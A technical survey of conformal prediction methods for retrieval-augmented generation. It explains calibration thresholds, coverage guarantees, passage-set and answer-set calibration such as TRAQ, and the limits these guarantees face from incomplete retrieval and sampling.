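# Conformal guarantees for retrieval-augmented generation pipelines

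## Retrieval-augmented generation and conformal prediction

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches passages from a document collection, and a language model, called the generator, uses them to answer a question. RAG reduces made-up answers but provides no estimate of how often the system will still be wrong. Conformal prediction, a statistical technique that Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop in the late 1990s, can provide one. It uses a sample of questions with known answers to set a cut-off so that the system's output meets a stated reliability target. It requires no assumptions about how the model works and few about the data.

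### The pipeline and its two failures

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a RAG system asked who played in the film *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland. James Mason is a correct answer. The retriever turns the question and each passage in the collection into vectors and ranks the passages by the inner product of their vectors with the question's. The generator then writes an answer from a prompt containing the question, a highly ranked passage and an instruction to answer briefly from the context. For this question, the ordinary pipeline returned Gary Busey, Judy Garland and Barbra Streisand. Busey and Streisand were in the 1976 remake.

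This error can arise in two basic ways. The gold passage (the one annotators marked as containing the evidence for the correct answer) may never have reached the prompt, perhaps because a passage about the remake outranked it. Or the gold passage was in the prompt and the generator wrote the wrong names anyway. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) adds an intermediate case, "packing failure", where the evidence is missing from the generator's final context. This has the same effect on the generator as a missing passage.

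Missing passages seem to cause more wrong answers than the model's failure to use the right ones. Among 200 wrong answers in *Graph Topology Meets Energy-Driven Pathfinding* (2026), the retriever had found no document with the gold evidence in 149 cases, and the model had the right context but still failed in 42. In *Beyond Retrieval Failure*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 multi-hop questions, whose answers depend on several documents. Their baseline system got 551 wrong. In 69% of those cases, it had missed at least one required passage during retrieval, while 9% were reasoning errors after retrieval.

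The same experiment shows why a guarantee should cover more than retrieval. Wei and colleagues kept the retriever and the collection fixed and gave the system a running list of unanswered sub-questions. Wrong answers with a missing passage fell from 382 to 234, but wrong answers overall fell only from 551 to 533, because the system now more often answered too early or gave up. In *A Systems-Level Analysis*, retrieving more passages found the evidence more often, but answer quality peaked at a moderate depth and then declined. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classified 2,588 failures in which four small models had been given the passage containing the answer. In 61% to 100% of these failures, depending on the model, the output had no meaningful overlap with that passage.

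### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single answer. In this setting, coverage is the probability that the set contains a correct answer, and the user chooses the permitted failure probability α. The standard reference is *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024). Split conformal prediction, the practical variant, needs a calibration set of n labelled questions that were not used to train the models.

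1. Fix a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number for how badly candidate answer y fits question x. Lower means a better fit.
2. For each of the n calibration questions, compute the score of its correct answer.
3. Sort these n scores and take the one of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the threshold.
4. For a new question, keep every candidate whose score is at or below the threshold.

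The resulting set contains the correct answer with probability at least 1 − α.

With n = 99 and α = 0.10, the rank is 100 × 0.90 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest calibration score. We can apply this to the Judy Garland question using the answer score from Li and colleagues, who sample 30 answers, group those with the same meaning, and score each group by minus its share of the samples. In this example, with invented numbers, the threshold is −0.10, which corresponds to 3 of the 30 samples. If "James Mason" appears in 6 samples, it scores −0.20 and is included in the prediction set. A name that appears once scores about −0.03 and is excluded.

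The coverage guarantee holds even if the model or its score is poor, but the prediction sets become less precise. If the generator seldom repeats its correct answers, the threshold rises, more candidates pass, and the sets get bigger.

### Why exchangeability is enough

The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new example are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution meet this condition, but it does not require independence.

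*Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) gives the argument in terms of ranks. When the score of the new question's correct answer is sorted with the 99 calibration scores, exchangeability makes it equally likely to land in any of the 100 positions, assuming no ties. If it lands in one of the lowest 90, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it is no larger than the 90th smallest calibration score and the answer enters the set. This happens with probability 90/100. The argument does not depend on the language model, the retriever or the shape of the data.

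The formula uses n + 1 because the new example is ranked together with the calibration examples. With n = 100 and a 90% target, naively choosing the 90th smallest score gives coverage of 90/101, or 89.1%, just short of the target. The formula gives rank 91 and coverage of 90.1%. Without ties, coverage never exceeds 1 − α by more than 1/(n + 1), but ties can make the excess larger. In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) calibrated on 2,000 claims, where the excess should have been at most about 0.05 percentage points, and saw as much as 5.4. They suspect, among other causes, that their scorer's probabilities cluster near the extremes.

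Two conditions of the conformal guarantee are easy to break in practice. The first is that nobody may use the calibration examples to design the score. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of an analyst who compares two models on the calibration data and keeps the better one, after which the guarantee no longer holds. Choosing a prompt by its results on the calibration questions would have the same effect. The second condition is exchangeability, which depends on the whole system and not only on the questions. In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) used conformal prediction to select retrieved text and warn that the guarantees do not hold generally, because exchangeability depends on the retriever setup.

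The number of calibration questions, n, also limits how small α can be. If α is smaller than 1/(n + 1), then (n + 1)(1 − α) is larger than n, and the threshold would have to be the score of rank n + 1, which does not exist. With 99 calibration questions, α = 0.01 still works (the threshold is the largest score), but α = 0.005 would require the 100th smallest of 99 scores. The convention in that case is to set the threshold to infinity and keep every candidate. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) shows why by adding a score of infinity to the calibration list as a stand-in for the unseen score. A target failure rate of one in a thousand needs at least 999 calibration questions for a finite threshold.

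Keeping every candidate answer guarantees that the correct one is included for a multiple-choice question, but not for free text, where the candidates are only the answers the generator wrote. Li and colleagues therefore assume that the gold passage is among the top passages retrieved and that a correct answer is among those sampled, and they tested on questions that met both conditions. Jenkins and Cardei attach a similar condition to their evidence sets, because calibration cannot add a supporting passage if the retriever returned none.

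### Average coverage, PAC coverage and single questions

The 90% in the example is an average over both new questions and calibration sets. A team that deploys a system has only one calibration set, which fixes the system's true coverage. For independent draws and scores without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of that coverage. With n = 99 and α = 0.10, it is Beta(90, 10), which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. The chance that the true coverage is below 90% is about 46%. With 999 calibration questions, the standard deviation shrinks to just under 1 percentage point, but the chance of coverage below 90% stays near one half.

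A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee deals with this by adding a second parameter, δ, and requiring coverage of at least 1 − α with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set. The threshold is still a ranked calibration score, but its rank is higher. It is set so that only m of the n calibration scores lie above it, where m is the largest integer satisfying P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ m) ≤ δ. For n = 99 and α = δ = 0.10, m is 5, so the threshold moves from the 90th smallest score to the 94th and the prediction sets grow. The PAC version also needs independent draws, because exchangeability alone does not ensure that the empirical distribution of the calibration scores approaches their true distribution.

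Neither guarantee applies to an individual question. Suppose 80% of users' questions are easy and covered 97.5% of the time, while the other 20% are hard and covered 60% of the time. Average coverage is exactly 90%, but a user with a hard question can't tell that their coverage is only 60%. Calibrating each group separately fixes this for a few groups chosen in advance, provided each has enough examples to clear the 1/(n + 1) floor. It doesn't work for single questions, because a group of one question has no calibration examples and its threshold is therefore infinite. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove more generally that, for continuously distributed inputs, any method that guarantees coverage at every input under every data distribution must include each possible answer, even a clearly wrong one, with probability at least 1 − α.

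### Errors that come in degrees

Coverage treats every failure alike. If a question needs four passages, missing one of them is a smaller failure than missing all four, and a user may prefer to limit the expected share missed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has an upper bound B and never rises as the setting λ becomes more cautious. Conformal risk control picks the least cautious λ for which

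(total calibration loss at λ + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

in effect charging the unseen question the worst possible loss. The expected loss on a new question is then at most α. With a loss of 1 for a missed answer and 0 otherwise, n = 99 and α = 0.10 allow 9 misses, which is the 90th smallest score again.

In RAG, extra passages can make answers worse, so the condition that the loss never rises can fail. Without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to B. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the condition supports the guarantee by making the choice of setting stable, and extends the guarantee to other stable procedures.

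*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) does not need the condition. It starts from a finite list of settings, each of which may combine several thresholds. For each setting, it tests the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α, correcting for the number of tests, and keeps the setting if it rejects the hypothesis. With probability at least 1 − δ, every setting it keeps has a risk of at most α, so the user can choose freely among them. The calibration examples must be independent draws, and the method sometimes keeps no settings. *Two-stage Risk Control with Application to Ranked Retrieval* (Xu, Ying and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for losses between 0 and 1, this PAC-type guarantee implies an expected risk of at most α + δ.

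### Three promises

Conformal methods for RAG offer three kinds of guarantee, each for a different form of output. TRAQ returns a set of answers. Claim filtering splits a long answer into individual statements and deletes the doubtful ones. Accept-or-abstain systems return either one answer or none.

| Promise | What counts as a failure | What the promise leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The answer set contains a correct answer | Every answer in the set is wrong | Which answer is the correct one |
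| Every retained claim is supported | At least one unsupported claim survives | How much of the answer survives |
| The error rate among accepted answers is bounded | An accepted answer is wrong | How many questions the system declines |

Guarantees for answer sets, for individual claims and for abstention are not interchangeable. When asked who appeared alongside Judy Garland, TRAQ returned Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. This succeeds as an answer set because it includes Mason, but it would fail as a list of five claims about who appeared alongside Garland. A filter that deletes every statement leaves no unsupported claims, and a system that declines every question never accepts a wrong answer, but neither gives the user the correct answer, James Mason.

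A 10% limit on the error rate among accepted answers is stricter than a 10% limit on the share of all questions for which the system accepts a wrong answer. If a system accepts its answers to 200 of 1,000 questions, the first limit permits 20 wrong answers among them. The second permits 100, which is half of the accepted answers.

A guarantee for a single stage provides none of the three. Kotte (2026) calculates in *PASC* that three independent stages, each with 90% coverage, all succeed together only 72.9% of the time.

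## Calibrating which passages are retrieved

Most RAG systems give the generator a fixed number of passages, often five or ten, for every question. Fixing the number gives no guarantee of how often those passages will include the evidence. A calibrated passage set replaces the fixed number with a threshold chosen on labelled questions, so that the set contains the evidence at a stated rate. The method is split conformal prediction, with passages rather than answers as the candidates.

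*CONFLARE* (Rouzrokh, Faghani and colleagues, 2024) describes an early version of this calibration for RAG. The method starts with questions that the document collection can answer, written by people or generated by a language model from sampled documents. For each question, a person or a model reads the passages in order, most similar first, until one contains an answer, and records that passage's similarity to the question. With a permitted error of 5%, the threshold is the similarity that 95% of the recorded values reach. For a new question, the system passes on every passage above the threshold, however many there are.

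CONFLARE is now mainly of historical interest. It uses a plain percentile without the n + 1 correction and reports no coverage figures. Rouzrokh and colleagues did foresee the main practical problem, that a low error rate can make the passage set too large for the generator's prompt.

### Similarity, rank or a model's rating

A similarity threshold works best when a similarity of 0.6 means the same thing for every question, but it usually doesn't. Intrator, Cohen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Streamlining Conformal Information Retrieval via Score Refinement* that scores differ in scale between questions, so questions with low scores can pull the threshold down and enlarge the retrieved sets for all the others. They retrieved 2,000 candidates per question and calibrated for 90% coverage. On FiQA, a collection of about 58,000 financial documents, the similarity threshold kept an average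 of 418 documents per question.

The alternative is to calibrate on rank, scoring each calibration question by the position of its first acceptable passage in the ranked list. If the 90th smallest of 99 such positions is 12, the system returns the top 12 passages for every new question. This is still a fixed top-k list, but k now has a guarantee. On FiQA, the rank threshold needed 90 documents and the similarity threshold 418, with coverage of 87% and 89% respectively. On SciFact, a smaller scientific collection, they needed 31 and 231, and both reached 91%. A better retriever with a larger embedding model reduced the FiQA figures to 38 documents for the rank threshold and 144 for the similarity threshold.

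A rank threshold cannot return fewer passages for an easy question. Intrator and colleagues therefore combined the two scores: they divided each similarity by the highest one for that question, then discounted the result by rank. With the original embedding model, this cut the sets to 57 documents on FiQA and 14 on SciFact, but coverage fell to 86% and 85%. On the fact-checking dataset FEVER, coverage was 87%. With 6,666 calibration questions and as many test questions, chance should move the FEVER figure by only about half a percentage point, so the shortfall is probably real. Intrator and colleagues describe the coverage as slightly lower and give no cause.

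A third option is to have a language model rate each passage's relevance from 0 to 1 and use one minus the rating as the score. This requires a model call for every passage. Models also tend to give the same few ratings, and a threshold cannot separate passages with equal ratings. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o as the rater, and coverage stayed at around 85% to 87% over a range of lower targets.

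A team has to measure set sizes on questions it did not use to set the threshold, whichever score it uses. *Per-Query Gating of LLM Rerankers for Multi-Hop Retrieval* (2026) withdraws the "conformal" set sizes of an earlier draft because they came from the same questions used to choose the threshold.

### At least one gold passage, or all of them

A question can have several gold passages, and the calibration score depends on how many of them the set must contain. Let G(x) be the gold passages for question x, C(x) the passages the system keeps, and s(x, p) the nonconformity score of passage p. To include at least one gold passage, calibrate on the best-scoring one:

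S(x) = min of s(x, p) over p in G(x), which gives P(C(x) contains at least one passage of G(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

To include all of them, calibrate on the worst-scoring one:

S(x) = max of s(x, p) over p in G(x), which gives P(C(x) contains every passage of G(x)) ≥ 1 − α.

The set contains at least one gold passage exactly when the lowest gold score is at or below the threshold, and it contains all of them exactly when the highest gold score is. In both cases, each question contributes one score, so the usual rank argument applies.

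Fisch, Schuster and colleagues (2020) introduced the minimum score in *Efficient Conformal Prediction via Cascaded Inference with Expanded Admission*. Their example is the claim that Michael Collins took part in the Apollo mission to the moon. The Wikipedia articles on Apollo 11, on Collins and on a 2019 documentary each support the claim, so a system needs to find only one of them. Fisch and colleagues prove that the resulting sets are on average no larger than sets that must contain one particular annotated passage.

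The question "Which university did Judy Garland's co-star in *A Star Is Born* attend?" needs two passages, one giving the cast of the 1954 film and the other a biography of James Mason. A passage on the 1976 remake is a distractor, meaning it looks relevant but does not support the answer. If this question were in the calibration set, with the invented scores below, it would contribute 0.20 under the at-least-one target and 0.55 under the all-gold target. Suppose the whole calibration set gives thresholds of 0.30 and 0.60, respectively.

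| Passage | Score | Gold? | At-least-one set (threshold 0.30) | All-gold set (threshold 0.60) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1954 film | 0.20 | Yes | Kept | Kept |
| The 1976 remake | 0.35 | No | Removed | Kept |
| Biography of James Mason | 0.55 | Yes | Removed | Kept |

The at-least-one set counts as a success, but it gives the generator Mason's name and nothing about his education. The biography scores badly because the question never mentions Mason, which is typical of multi-hop questions. Such questions need the all-gold target, but its higher threshold often also includes distractors.

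Jenkins and Cardei compared the two methods on a fact-checking dataset with a 90% target. Calibrating on the minimum gave sets that averaged 3.3 passages and contained at least one gold passage for 92% of claims, but all of them for only 46%. Calibrating on the maximum retrieved all the gold passages for 92% of claims, but increased the average set size to 8.3 passages.

The all-gold target can also ask for too much. If two passages both give the film's cast, the system needs only one of them, plus the biography. The score that fits this case takes the worst passage within each sufficient group, and then the best group:

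S(x) = min over sufficient groups E of (max of s(x, p) over p in E).

This reduces to the minimum when each gold passage is sufficient alone, and to the maximum when all are needed. Annotators must mark which combinations of passages are sufficient, which is more work than marking passages one by one.

Risk control can instead limit the average share of gold passages missed. In an image-labelling experiment, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) found that requiring every correct label gave larger sets than limiting the share missed. Limiting the share missed is a reasonable compromise for a broad question where each passage adds something, but half of the evidence is little use for the question about Mason.

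### Calibrating with only some of the labels

Finding the first acceptable passage for every calibration question can take a lot of reading. Yu, Gu and colleagues (2026) show in *Conformal Prediction under Partial Verification* that much of this reading is unnecessary. The threshold is a single value from the ranked positions of these passages, so the exact position doesn't matter for a question whose first acceptable passage is known to lie beyond the threshold. Their procedure checks the top passage for every question, then the second passage for every question still without an acceptable one, and so on. It stops as soon as the results determine the threshold.

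In the paper's example with five questions, the threshold is the smallest depth at which four questions have an acceptable passage. Four questions have their first acceptable passage at ranks 1, 2, 2 and 2, while the fifth takes ten checks to resolve. Searching each list until its question is resolved therefore takes 17 checks. The new procedure takes nine, five at the first rank and four at the second, and stops with the same threshold of 2.

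Yu and colleagues tested this on 97 search questions from the TREC Deep Learning track, using 40 for calibration and averaging over thousands of random splits. For an 80% target, the system returned 10.5 passages on average, and 81.6% of the sets contained a relevant one. Calibration took 174 relevance judgments instead of 265. For a 90% target, it returned 16.8 passages on average, 89.9% of the sets contained a relevant one, and calibration took 209 judgments instead of 264. The higher target saves fewer judgments because it sets a deeper threshold, which leaves fewer searches to cut short.

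The passage sets are exactly those that full labelling would have produced, so the reduced labelling does not lower coverage. The sets would probably be larger in a live system, though, because the experiment ranked only passages that TREC assessors had already judged, and unjudged passages would also take up places in a live system's list. The experiment also generated no answers, so it provides no evidence about answer quality.

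### Counting passages instead of questions

Chakraborty and colleagues used a different target again. They split retrieved documents into snippets of about 500 characters and calibrated on every relevant snippet, pooling all the questions. The guarantee is

P(the filter keeps snippet p, given that p is relevant) ≥ 1 − α.

They tested it on two document collections, NeuCLIR and RAGTIME, with different topics for calibration and testing. Coverage met or slightly exceeded the target on both. On NeuCLIR they also generated answers and scored them with ARGUE F1, which compares an answer with facts that human annotators had listed. Without filtering, the score was 0.69.

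| Target coverage | Context removed, embedding score | F1, embedding score | Context removed, GPT-4o rating | F1, GPT-4o rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 22.2% | 0.72 | 46.5% | 0.71 |
| 90% | 35.0% | 0.70 | 58.0% | 0.70 |
| 80% | 52.8% | 0.68 | 57.8% | 0.68 |

The gains at 95% and 90% are statistically significant but small. The stronger result is that the GPT-4o filter removed more than half of the context with no measurable loss. At the 95% target it removed twice as much as the embedding filter, which suggests that its ratings separate relevant from irrelevant text better, even though they are coarse.

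The comparison with uncalibrated filters is harder to interpret. A fixed cosine threshold of 0.50 removed 35% of the context and kept 76% of the relevant snippets. The calibrated embedding filter also removed 35%, but with a target of keeping 90% of the relevant snippets. Both filters are single cosine thresholds, so if they remove the same text, they should keep the same snippets. The gap may arise because the 76% is a mean across questions (with a standard deviation of 20 points), while the conformal target applies to snippets pooled across questions.

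Those two averages can differ widely. Suppose 10 broad questions have 50 gold passages each and 90 narrow questions have one each, for a total of 590. A filter that keeps 531 of these passages meets a 90% target. If the 59 it loses all belong to narrow questions, only 41 of the 100 questions have any evidence left.

Pooling also weakens the guarantee. Snippets on the same topic resemble each other, so swapping a calibration snippet with one from a new topic changes the joint distribution. The 1,440 NeuCLIR calibration snippets therefore provide less information than 1,440 independent examples would. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers and also labeled the snippets for relevance. Only a tenth of the labels were checked manually, so the guarantee strictly covers the snippets that Llama would label relevant.

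Geissler and colleagues also calibrated on individual passages, on 13 question-answering datasets. They took the top ten passages from BM25, a keyword-based ranking method, and set α to 0.10. A passage counted as correct if it came from the right source document and, on Natural Questions, also resembled the reference answer closely enough. Llama 3 8B then answered with and without the filter, and GPT-3.5 judged the answers for consistency. Five of the datasets show the range of results:

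| Dataset | Questions with at least one passage kept | Passages kept | Answer consistency, no filter | Answer consistency, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 97.9% | 27.0% | 74.5% | 78.8% |
| ExpertQA | 93.7% | 66.9% | 53.0% | 59.5% |
| Natural Questions | 91.1% | 74.9% | 65.3% | 65.1% |
| FinQA | 75.8% | 72.6% | 59.7% | 49.5% |
| TAT-QA | 61.4% | 61.4% | 65.3% | 49.7% |

On TAT-QA, a dataset of financial questions, the filter kept either all ten passages or none, leaving nearly 39% of questions without context. Across the 13 datasets, answer consistency fell by 9 to 16 points on the three with the lowest share of questions for which the filter kept at least one passage. On the other ten, it changed by between −0.2 and +6.5 points. A low share is therefore a useful warning sign before deployment, but the share isn't a coverage rate because it counts any passage above the threshold,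 correct or not.

Geissler and colleagues at one point write their guarantee as the probability that a kept passage is correct. But calibrating on correct passages controls the probability that the filter keeps a correct passage. The two probabilities differ greatly in practice. In Jenkins and Cardei's sets with 92% coverage, on average fewer than half of the passages were gold.

### The candidate-pool ceiling

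No threshold can recover a correct passage that the first search did not return. This explains much of the trouble on FinQA and TAT-QA, where BM25 often failed to put a correct passage in the top ten. Missing passages contribute no calibration scores, so the threshold reflects only the correct passages that BM25 found.

Teams usually exclude questions from the calibration set when the pool lacks the evidence to answer them, which makes the guarantee conditional on the evidence being in the pool. If the pool contains the evidence for 92% of questions, a 90% conditional guarantee ensures that it is retrieved for only 0.92 × 0.90 = 82.8% of all questions. Reaching 90% overall would require a conditional target of 97.8%. If the pool contained the evidence for only 88% of questions, no threshold could reach 90% overall.

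Yu and colleagues instead keep these questions and give them a score of infinity. With 99 calibration questions and α = 0.10, the threshold is finite with up to nine such questions and infinite with ten or more. The probability that the threshold is finite and the set contains no acceptable passage is then at most α, with no condition on the pool. In their test on sampled solutions to mathematics problems, 9.6% of the problems had no correct candidate. The threshold was always finite at α = 0.20, but it was infinite in 43% of the splits at α = 0.10. Keeping the questions seems the better approach for most teams, because they can at least tell from an infinite threshold that the search needs fixing.

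For multi-hop questions, the ceiling combines with the problem of counting passages, so a filter that keeps 90% of the gold passages present in the pool can leave fewer than 90% of questions with full evidence. If 1,000 questions need two passages each and the pool contains both for 850 of them, the filter loses 170 of those 1,700 gold passages. That leaves 680 questions (68%) with both passages if each loss affects a different question, or 765 (76.5%) if the losses come in pairs.

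Better search raises the maximum coverage that calibration can achieve. *HyperProve* (2026) splits a multi-hop question into sub-questions and searches for each one in turn. Its top ten passages contained 98.2% of the gold passages on the benchmark 2Wiki, 96.2% on HotpotQA and 82.3% on MuSiQue, which is 7 to 15 points above the strongest earlier iterative methods. These figures are again shares of passages, so the share of questions with all their gold passages could be lower. If every MuSiQue question needed exactly two passages, as few as 65% of questions could have both in the top ten.

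All these figures assume that annotators marked every relevant passage, which is unlikely in a large collection. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) shows how to check the pool by labelling random samples from inside and outside it. If L is a lower confidence bound on the number of relevant passages inside and U an upper bound on the number outside, the pool's recall is at least L / (L + U). For a single question, this bound is often weak. If an annotator labels 3,000 random passages from outside the pool and finds none relevant, up to about 0.1% of the passages outside could still be relevant at 95% confidence. In a collection of a million passages, that is about 1,000, far more than the number relevant to most questions.

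## Combining passage sets and answer sets

A calibrated passage set gives no guarantee about the final answer. TRAQ, which Li and colleagues presented at NAACL in 2024, was the first method to guarantee coverage for retrieval and answering together. It calibrates passage sets and answer sets separately, then combines them using the union bound. Under this bound, the chance that at least one stage fails is at most the sum of each stage's chance of failing. Li's workshop paper *TRAC* (2023) had tested the idea on a single dataset, Natural Questions.

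### From a question to a set of answers

The user sets the error budget α, which is the total permitted failure probability. TRAQ splits α into α_Ret for the retriever and α_LLM for the generator. An even split is simplest, but TRAQ searches for one that gives smaller sets. It then handles each question in five steps.

1. The retriever fetches the 20 passages with the largest inner products with the question. TRAQ keeps those that reach a threshold, calibrated on the inner products between past questions and their gold passages.
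2. For each kept passage, the generator gets a separate prompt with the question and that passage alone, and writes 30 answers.
3. TRAQ groups answers with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if their Rouge score, a measure of word overlap, is above 0.7. In a second version, a language model judges whether each answer implies the other.
4. The confidence of a group is its share of the 30 answers. TRAQ keeps the groups whose share reaches a second threshold, which gives one answer set per passage.
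5. TRAQ takes the union of these answer sets and merges duplicates.

To calibrate the second threshold, TRAQ has the generator produce 30 answers to each calibration question from that question's gold passage, then records the share of those answers that fall in the correct group.

The table below uses invented inner products and sample counts to show how TRAQ could arrive at the five names it returned for the Judy Garland question. To be included, a passage needs an inner product of at least 75, and an answer must appear in at least 3 of the 30 samples.

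| Passage | Inner product | Answers sampled | Answer set |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 1976 remake | 82 | Judy Garland 26, Gary Busey 2, Barbra Streisand 2 | Judy Garland |
| The 1954 film (gold) | 80 | James Mason 22, Judy Garland 6, Jack Carson 2 | James Mason, Judy Garland |
| The 2018 remake | 78 | Lady Gaga 28, Bradley Cooper 2 | Lady Gaga |
| Biography of Judy Garland | 77 | Sid Luft 16, Danny Kaye 9, James Mason 3, Mickey Rooney 2 | Sid Luft, Danny Kaye, James Mason |
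| The 1937 original | 71 | None (passage removed) | None |

The highest-ranked passage is about the wrong film, so a pipeline that used only that passage would never produce the answer James Mason. TRAQ finds this answer because it also samples answers from the gold passage. This takes a lot of computation, since the four kept passages require 120 generated answers. Li and colleagues put the typical number of passages at around 15, which would require about 450 generated answers per question.

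The grouping step makes mistakes. When asked who plays Zack and Cody in *The Suite Life*, TRAQ returned "Dylan and Cole Sprouse" and "Dylan Sprouse" as separate answers. Splitting a correct answer into several groups lowers its share of the samples, which tends to loosen the threshold and enlarge the sets. The guarantee still holds because the same grouping applies to calibration questions. Merging different answers is more harmful because a group can then count as correct even though the answer that represents it is wrong.

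### Why the union preserves the guarantee

Let p\* be the gold passage for question q and r\* a correct answer. C_Ret(q) is the passage set, C_LLM(q, p) is the answer set for passage p, and C_Agg(q) is the union of the answer sets for all passages in C_Ret(q). The proof has four steps.

1. Calibrating the retriever gives P(p\* is not in C_Ret(q)) ≤ α_Ret.
2. Calibrating the generator on gold passages gives P(r\* is not in C_LLM(q, p\*)) ≤ α_LLM.
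3. If p\* is in C_Ret(q), then C_LLM(q, p\*) is one of the sets in the union. If r\* is also in C_LLM(q, p\*), it is therefore in C_Agg(q). So the union can miss r\* only if at least one of the failures in steps 1 and 2 occurs.
4. By the union bound, P(r\* is not in C_Agg(q)) ≤ α_Ret + α_LLM = α.

The bound holds even if the two failures are not independent. Suppose each stage fails on 5 of 100 questions. The union misses at most five correct answers if both stages fail on the same questions, and at most ten if they fail on different ones, which the bound already allows for. Because the bound doesn't require independence, TRAQ can set both thresholds on the same calibration questions. In the PAC version, each threshold gets a confidence level of 1 − δ/2, and a second union bound gives confidence of at least 1 − δ that both guarantees hold.

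The proof also shows why it is enough to calibrate the generator on gold passages. Step 2 concerns the answer set for the gold passage, which exists whether or not the retriever keeps that passage. The answer sets for the other passages have no guarantee and may contain only wrong answers, but adding them to the union cannot remove a correct answer that the gold passage contributed.

This argument depends on giving each passage its own prompt. Most RAG systems put all retrieved passages into one prompt, where a distractor can change what the generator writes from the gold passage. A threshold calibrated on prompts with only the gold passage would have no guarantee for prompts that mix it with others. To keep the guarantee, a team would have to calibrate on the same kind of mixed prompt it uses in deployment.

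TRAQ prompts the generator with each passage separately, which is a drawback for multi-hop questions. No single passage states which university Judy Garland's co-star attended, so the generator could answer only by guessing or from memory. TRAQ's guarantee is therefore effectively limited to questions that a single passage can answer.

### Questions outside the guarantee

The proof requires the gold passage to be in the retriever's top 20 and at least one of the 30 answers generated from that passage to be correct. Li and colleagues selected 1,000 questions per dataset that met both conditions and calibrated and tested only on those.

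A live system also receives questions that fail them. If a share p of all questions meets both conditions, the guarantee shrinks in the same way as for an incomplete candidate pool:

P(the answer set contains a correct answer) ≥ p(1 − α).

With p = 0.8 and α = 0.10, the guaranteed coverage is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Actual coverage may be higher because another passage sometimes leads to a correct answer when the gold passage does not.

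For BioASQ, a biomedical dataset used in TRAQ, Li and colleagues trained a retriever on a collection of only 56,795 passages. The retriever put a relevant passage in the top 20 for 75.7% of the test questions, which shows how low p can be. Even if GPT-3.5 had always produced a correct answer from the gold passage, a 90% target would guarantee only about 68% coverage over all such questions. Larger collections contain more distractors and would probably make retrieval harder.

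The generator's part of p depends strongly on what counts as correct. In *MiRD*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to TriviaQA questions from Llama 3.1 8B, without retrieval, and scored them by sentence similarity to the reference answer. With 20 samples per question, 0.4% of questions had no correct sample when the similarity threshold was 0.5, and 7.6% had none when it was 0.7. With five samples, the figures were 1.1% and 13.5%. Drawing more samples helps, but a lenient threshold can bring the failure rate close to zero without improving the answers.

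TRAQ uses a lenient test of correctness, accepting any answer whose Rouge-1 score against the annotated answer exceeds 0.3. Rouge-1 measures the overlap of single words, so "James Dean" scores 0.5 against "James Mason" and passes. TRAQ guarantees only that the set contains an answer that passes this test.

The gap is much larger with stricter matching and harder questions. Azizi (2026), in *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, sampled 50 answers per question from three models of 4 to 9 billion parameters, again without retrieval, and calibrated for 90% coverage. For Qwen3-8B, a correct answer appeared among the samples for 81.1% of TriviaQA questions, 53.3% of PopQA questions and 36.7% of SimpleQA questions. Coverage exactly equalled the share of questions with a correct sample in these three cases and in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and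 dataset overall, so the samples, not the threshold, determined coverage in those combinations.

A larger generator closed little of this gap. Across Azizi's datasets, the share of questions with a correct sample rose from 61.1% for Qwen3-8B to 66.0% for Qwen3-32B. Retrieval should help much more, because SimpleQA and PopQA mostly ask for obscure facts that a passage can supply. However, p would then also depend on whether the retriever finds that passage.

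Several newer methods count the absence of a correct sample as a failure and estimate how often it occurs. Hu and colleagues keep all N calibration questions, count those with no correct sample, and estimate the failure rate as (count + 1)/(N + 1). Averaged over calibration sets, this estimate is at least the true rate. If 60 of 300 questions have no correct sample, the estimate is 61/301, or 20.3%. Adding α = 0.10 for the selection step gives a total of 30.3%, so the guaranteed coverage is 69.7%. The selection step also assumes that the scores of the reference answers in calibration are exchangeable with the score of the best correct sample on a new question.

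*SAFER* (2025) calibrates the number of samples instead, and abstains if even the largest number allowed cannot meet the target. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) computes the lowest error rate achievable with a given number of samples and offers guarantees only above that rate. Either approach would improve on TRAQ's filtered calibration set, because a team would learn before deployment if its target cannot be met. For a full RAG pipeline, both would also need to count questions with a missing gold passage.

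### Adding "I do not know"

For questions the generator cannot answer, Li and colleagues proposed instead adding "I do not know" to the answer set and counting it as the right response. They trained a classifier on 6,899 questions to predict, from a question and its gold passage, whether GPT-3.5 would answer correctly. The classifier was right for 95% of test questions. They then calibrated it on questions that GPT-3.5 had failed, choosing a threshold so that the set for such a question includes "I do not know" with probability at least 1 − α.

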